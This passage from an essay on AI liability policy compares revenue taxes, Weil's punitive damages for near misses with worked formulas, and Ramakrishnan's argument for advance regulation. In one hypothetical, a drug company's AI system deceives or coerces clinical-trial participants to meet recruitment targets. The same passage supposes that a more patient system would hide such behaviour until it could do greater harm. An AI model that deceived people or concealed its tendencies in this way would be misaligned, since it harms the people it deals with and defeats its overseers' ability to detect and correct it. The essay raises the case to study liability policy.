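| Trout's government scheme | Experts' estimates of the risk | Cover for disasters, and safety research | Yes, if experts assess each developer |
| Windfall Clause | Extremely large profits | The public | No |
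| Altman's tax | Market value | All adult citizens | No |
| Token tax | Revenue | Redistribution | No |

The last three follow benefit most closely, although revenue is a poor measure of gain. They might be good ways to spread the wealth that AI creates, but someone injured by an AI system would have no better claim to the money than anyone else. Under a 3% token tax, the company in the running example would pay $3 million on revenue of $100 million, whether or not it bought the safeguard.

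### Charging for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. To put a price on the risk of such disasters before they happen, without a levy, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal it.

In Weil's example, a drug company's AI system can't recruit enough people for a clinical trial by honest means, so it deceives or coerces them. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The system has shown that it will act against its users' wishes, and a more patient one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. In a version with numbers from LawAI, a legal research institute, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that releasing the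 system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

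N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $2 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. E_P measures how much precautions that reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

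Suppose the connection is 1 for half of the participants and 0.2 for the other half, perhaps because an ordinary dosing error harmed the second group. The average is 0.6, so each person in the first group would receive about $33 million and each in the second about $7 million, for the same total of $2 billion. A developer would then save more by preventing deception than by preventing dosing errors.

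The post is less clear about C_T, because its formula uses expected harm but it also suggests that courts could measure the harm the system actually did. If the trial had only a 10% chance of injuring anyone, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, and the formula gives each participant $200 million. If courts used actual harm instead, each award would be $20 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. But the $200 million awards add up to $20 billion, which would bankrupt the $5 billion company.

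Weil acknowledges this kind of limit. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a company and its insurers could pay. If there are only ten, the catastrophe can be only ten times larger. For the uninsured $5 billion company, that would be barely enough to cover the $50 billion catastrophe, and only if the company had to pay everything it had for each near miss.

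A court would also have to estimate N, and Weil suggests that evaluators identify ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe that way. The total would be a minimum, because they might overlook some ways. They would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known at the time of release, ignoring the later accident.

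Trout doubts that courts could do this consistently, and thinks developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Such large awards might also violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. The E_P term is meant to discourage this, but it is one of the hardest terms to estimate. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

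### Ramakrishnan's case for rules in advance

Ramakrishnan argues for regulation more directly, partly because of how liability affects a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care.

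In a second example, a developer worth $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and Ramakrishnan describes three safety programmes it could adopt. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to society | Company's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
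| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable company would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the other two. This could be enough to make it adopt the advanced programme. A company certain to lose in court with the basic programme would choose the advanced one if that reduced its chance of losing to below 40%. But it would never choose the comprehensive programme for financial reasons, because $200 million is more than it expects to lose by doing nothing. A court applying the Hand formula correctly would require that programme, but the company would still be better off being negligent.

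Liability can make a company more reckless after a disaster. A company awaiting a judgment that would bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new product that could earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI developer in this position would race even faster towards superhuman AI.

Besides the penalties for failing to investigate, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a catastrophe if the developer didn't take a precaution that might have prevented it and that a comparable company already used. Such penalties take effect only after the harm, so Ramakrishnan also wants government officials or independent experts to check developers' safety work beforehand. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026 those capabilities were emerging,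 and Ramakrishnan had changed position.

Weil argued in 2024 that no regulator could write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of banning models above a certain level of capability. Ramakrishnan's proposal depends less on knowing the right safeguards, since it begins by requiring developers to identify the risks. Where a good safeguard is known, regulation also avoids the judgment-proof problem. The $5 billion company can afford the comprehensive programme, and a regulator could forbid it to release the model without one. Shavell objects that a company that follows the rules doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains, so it may still release products that cost society more than they are worth. Here the remaining harm is an expected $200 million a year, if the risk is annual.
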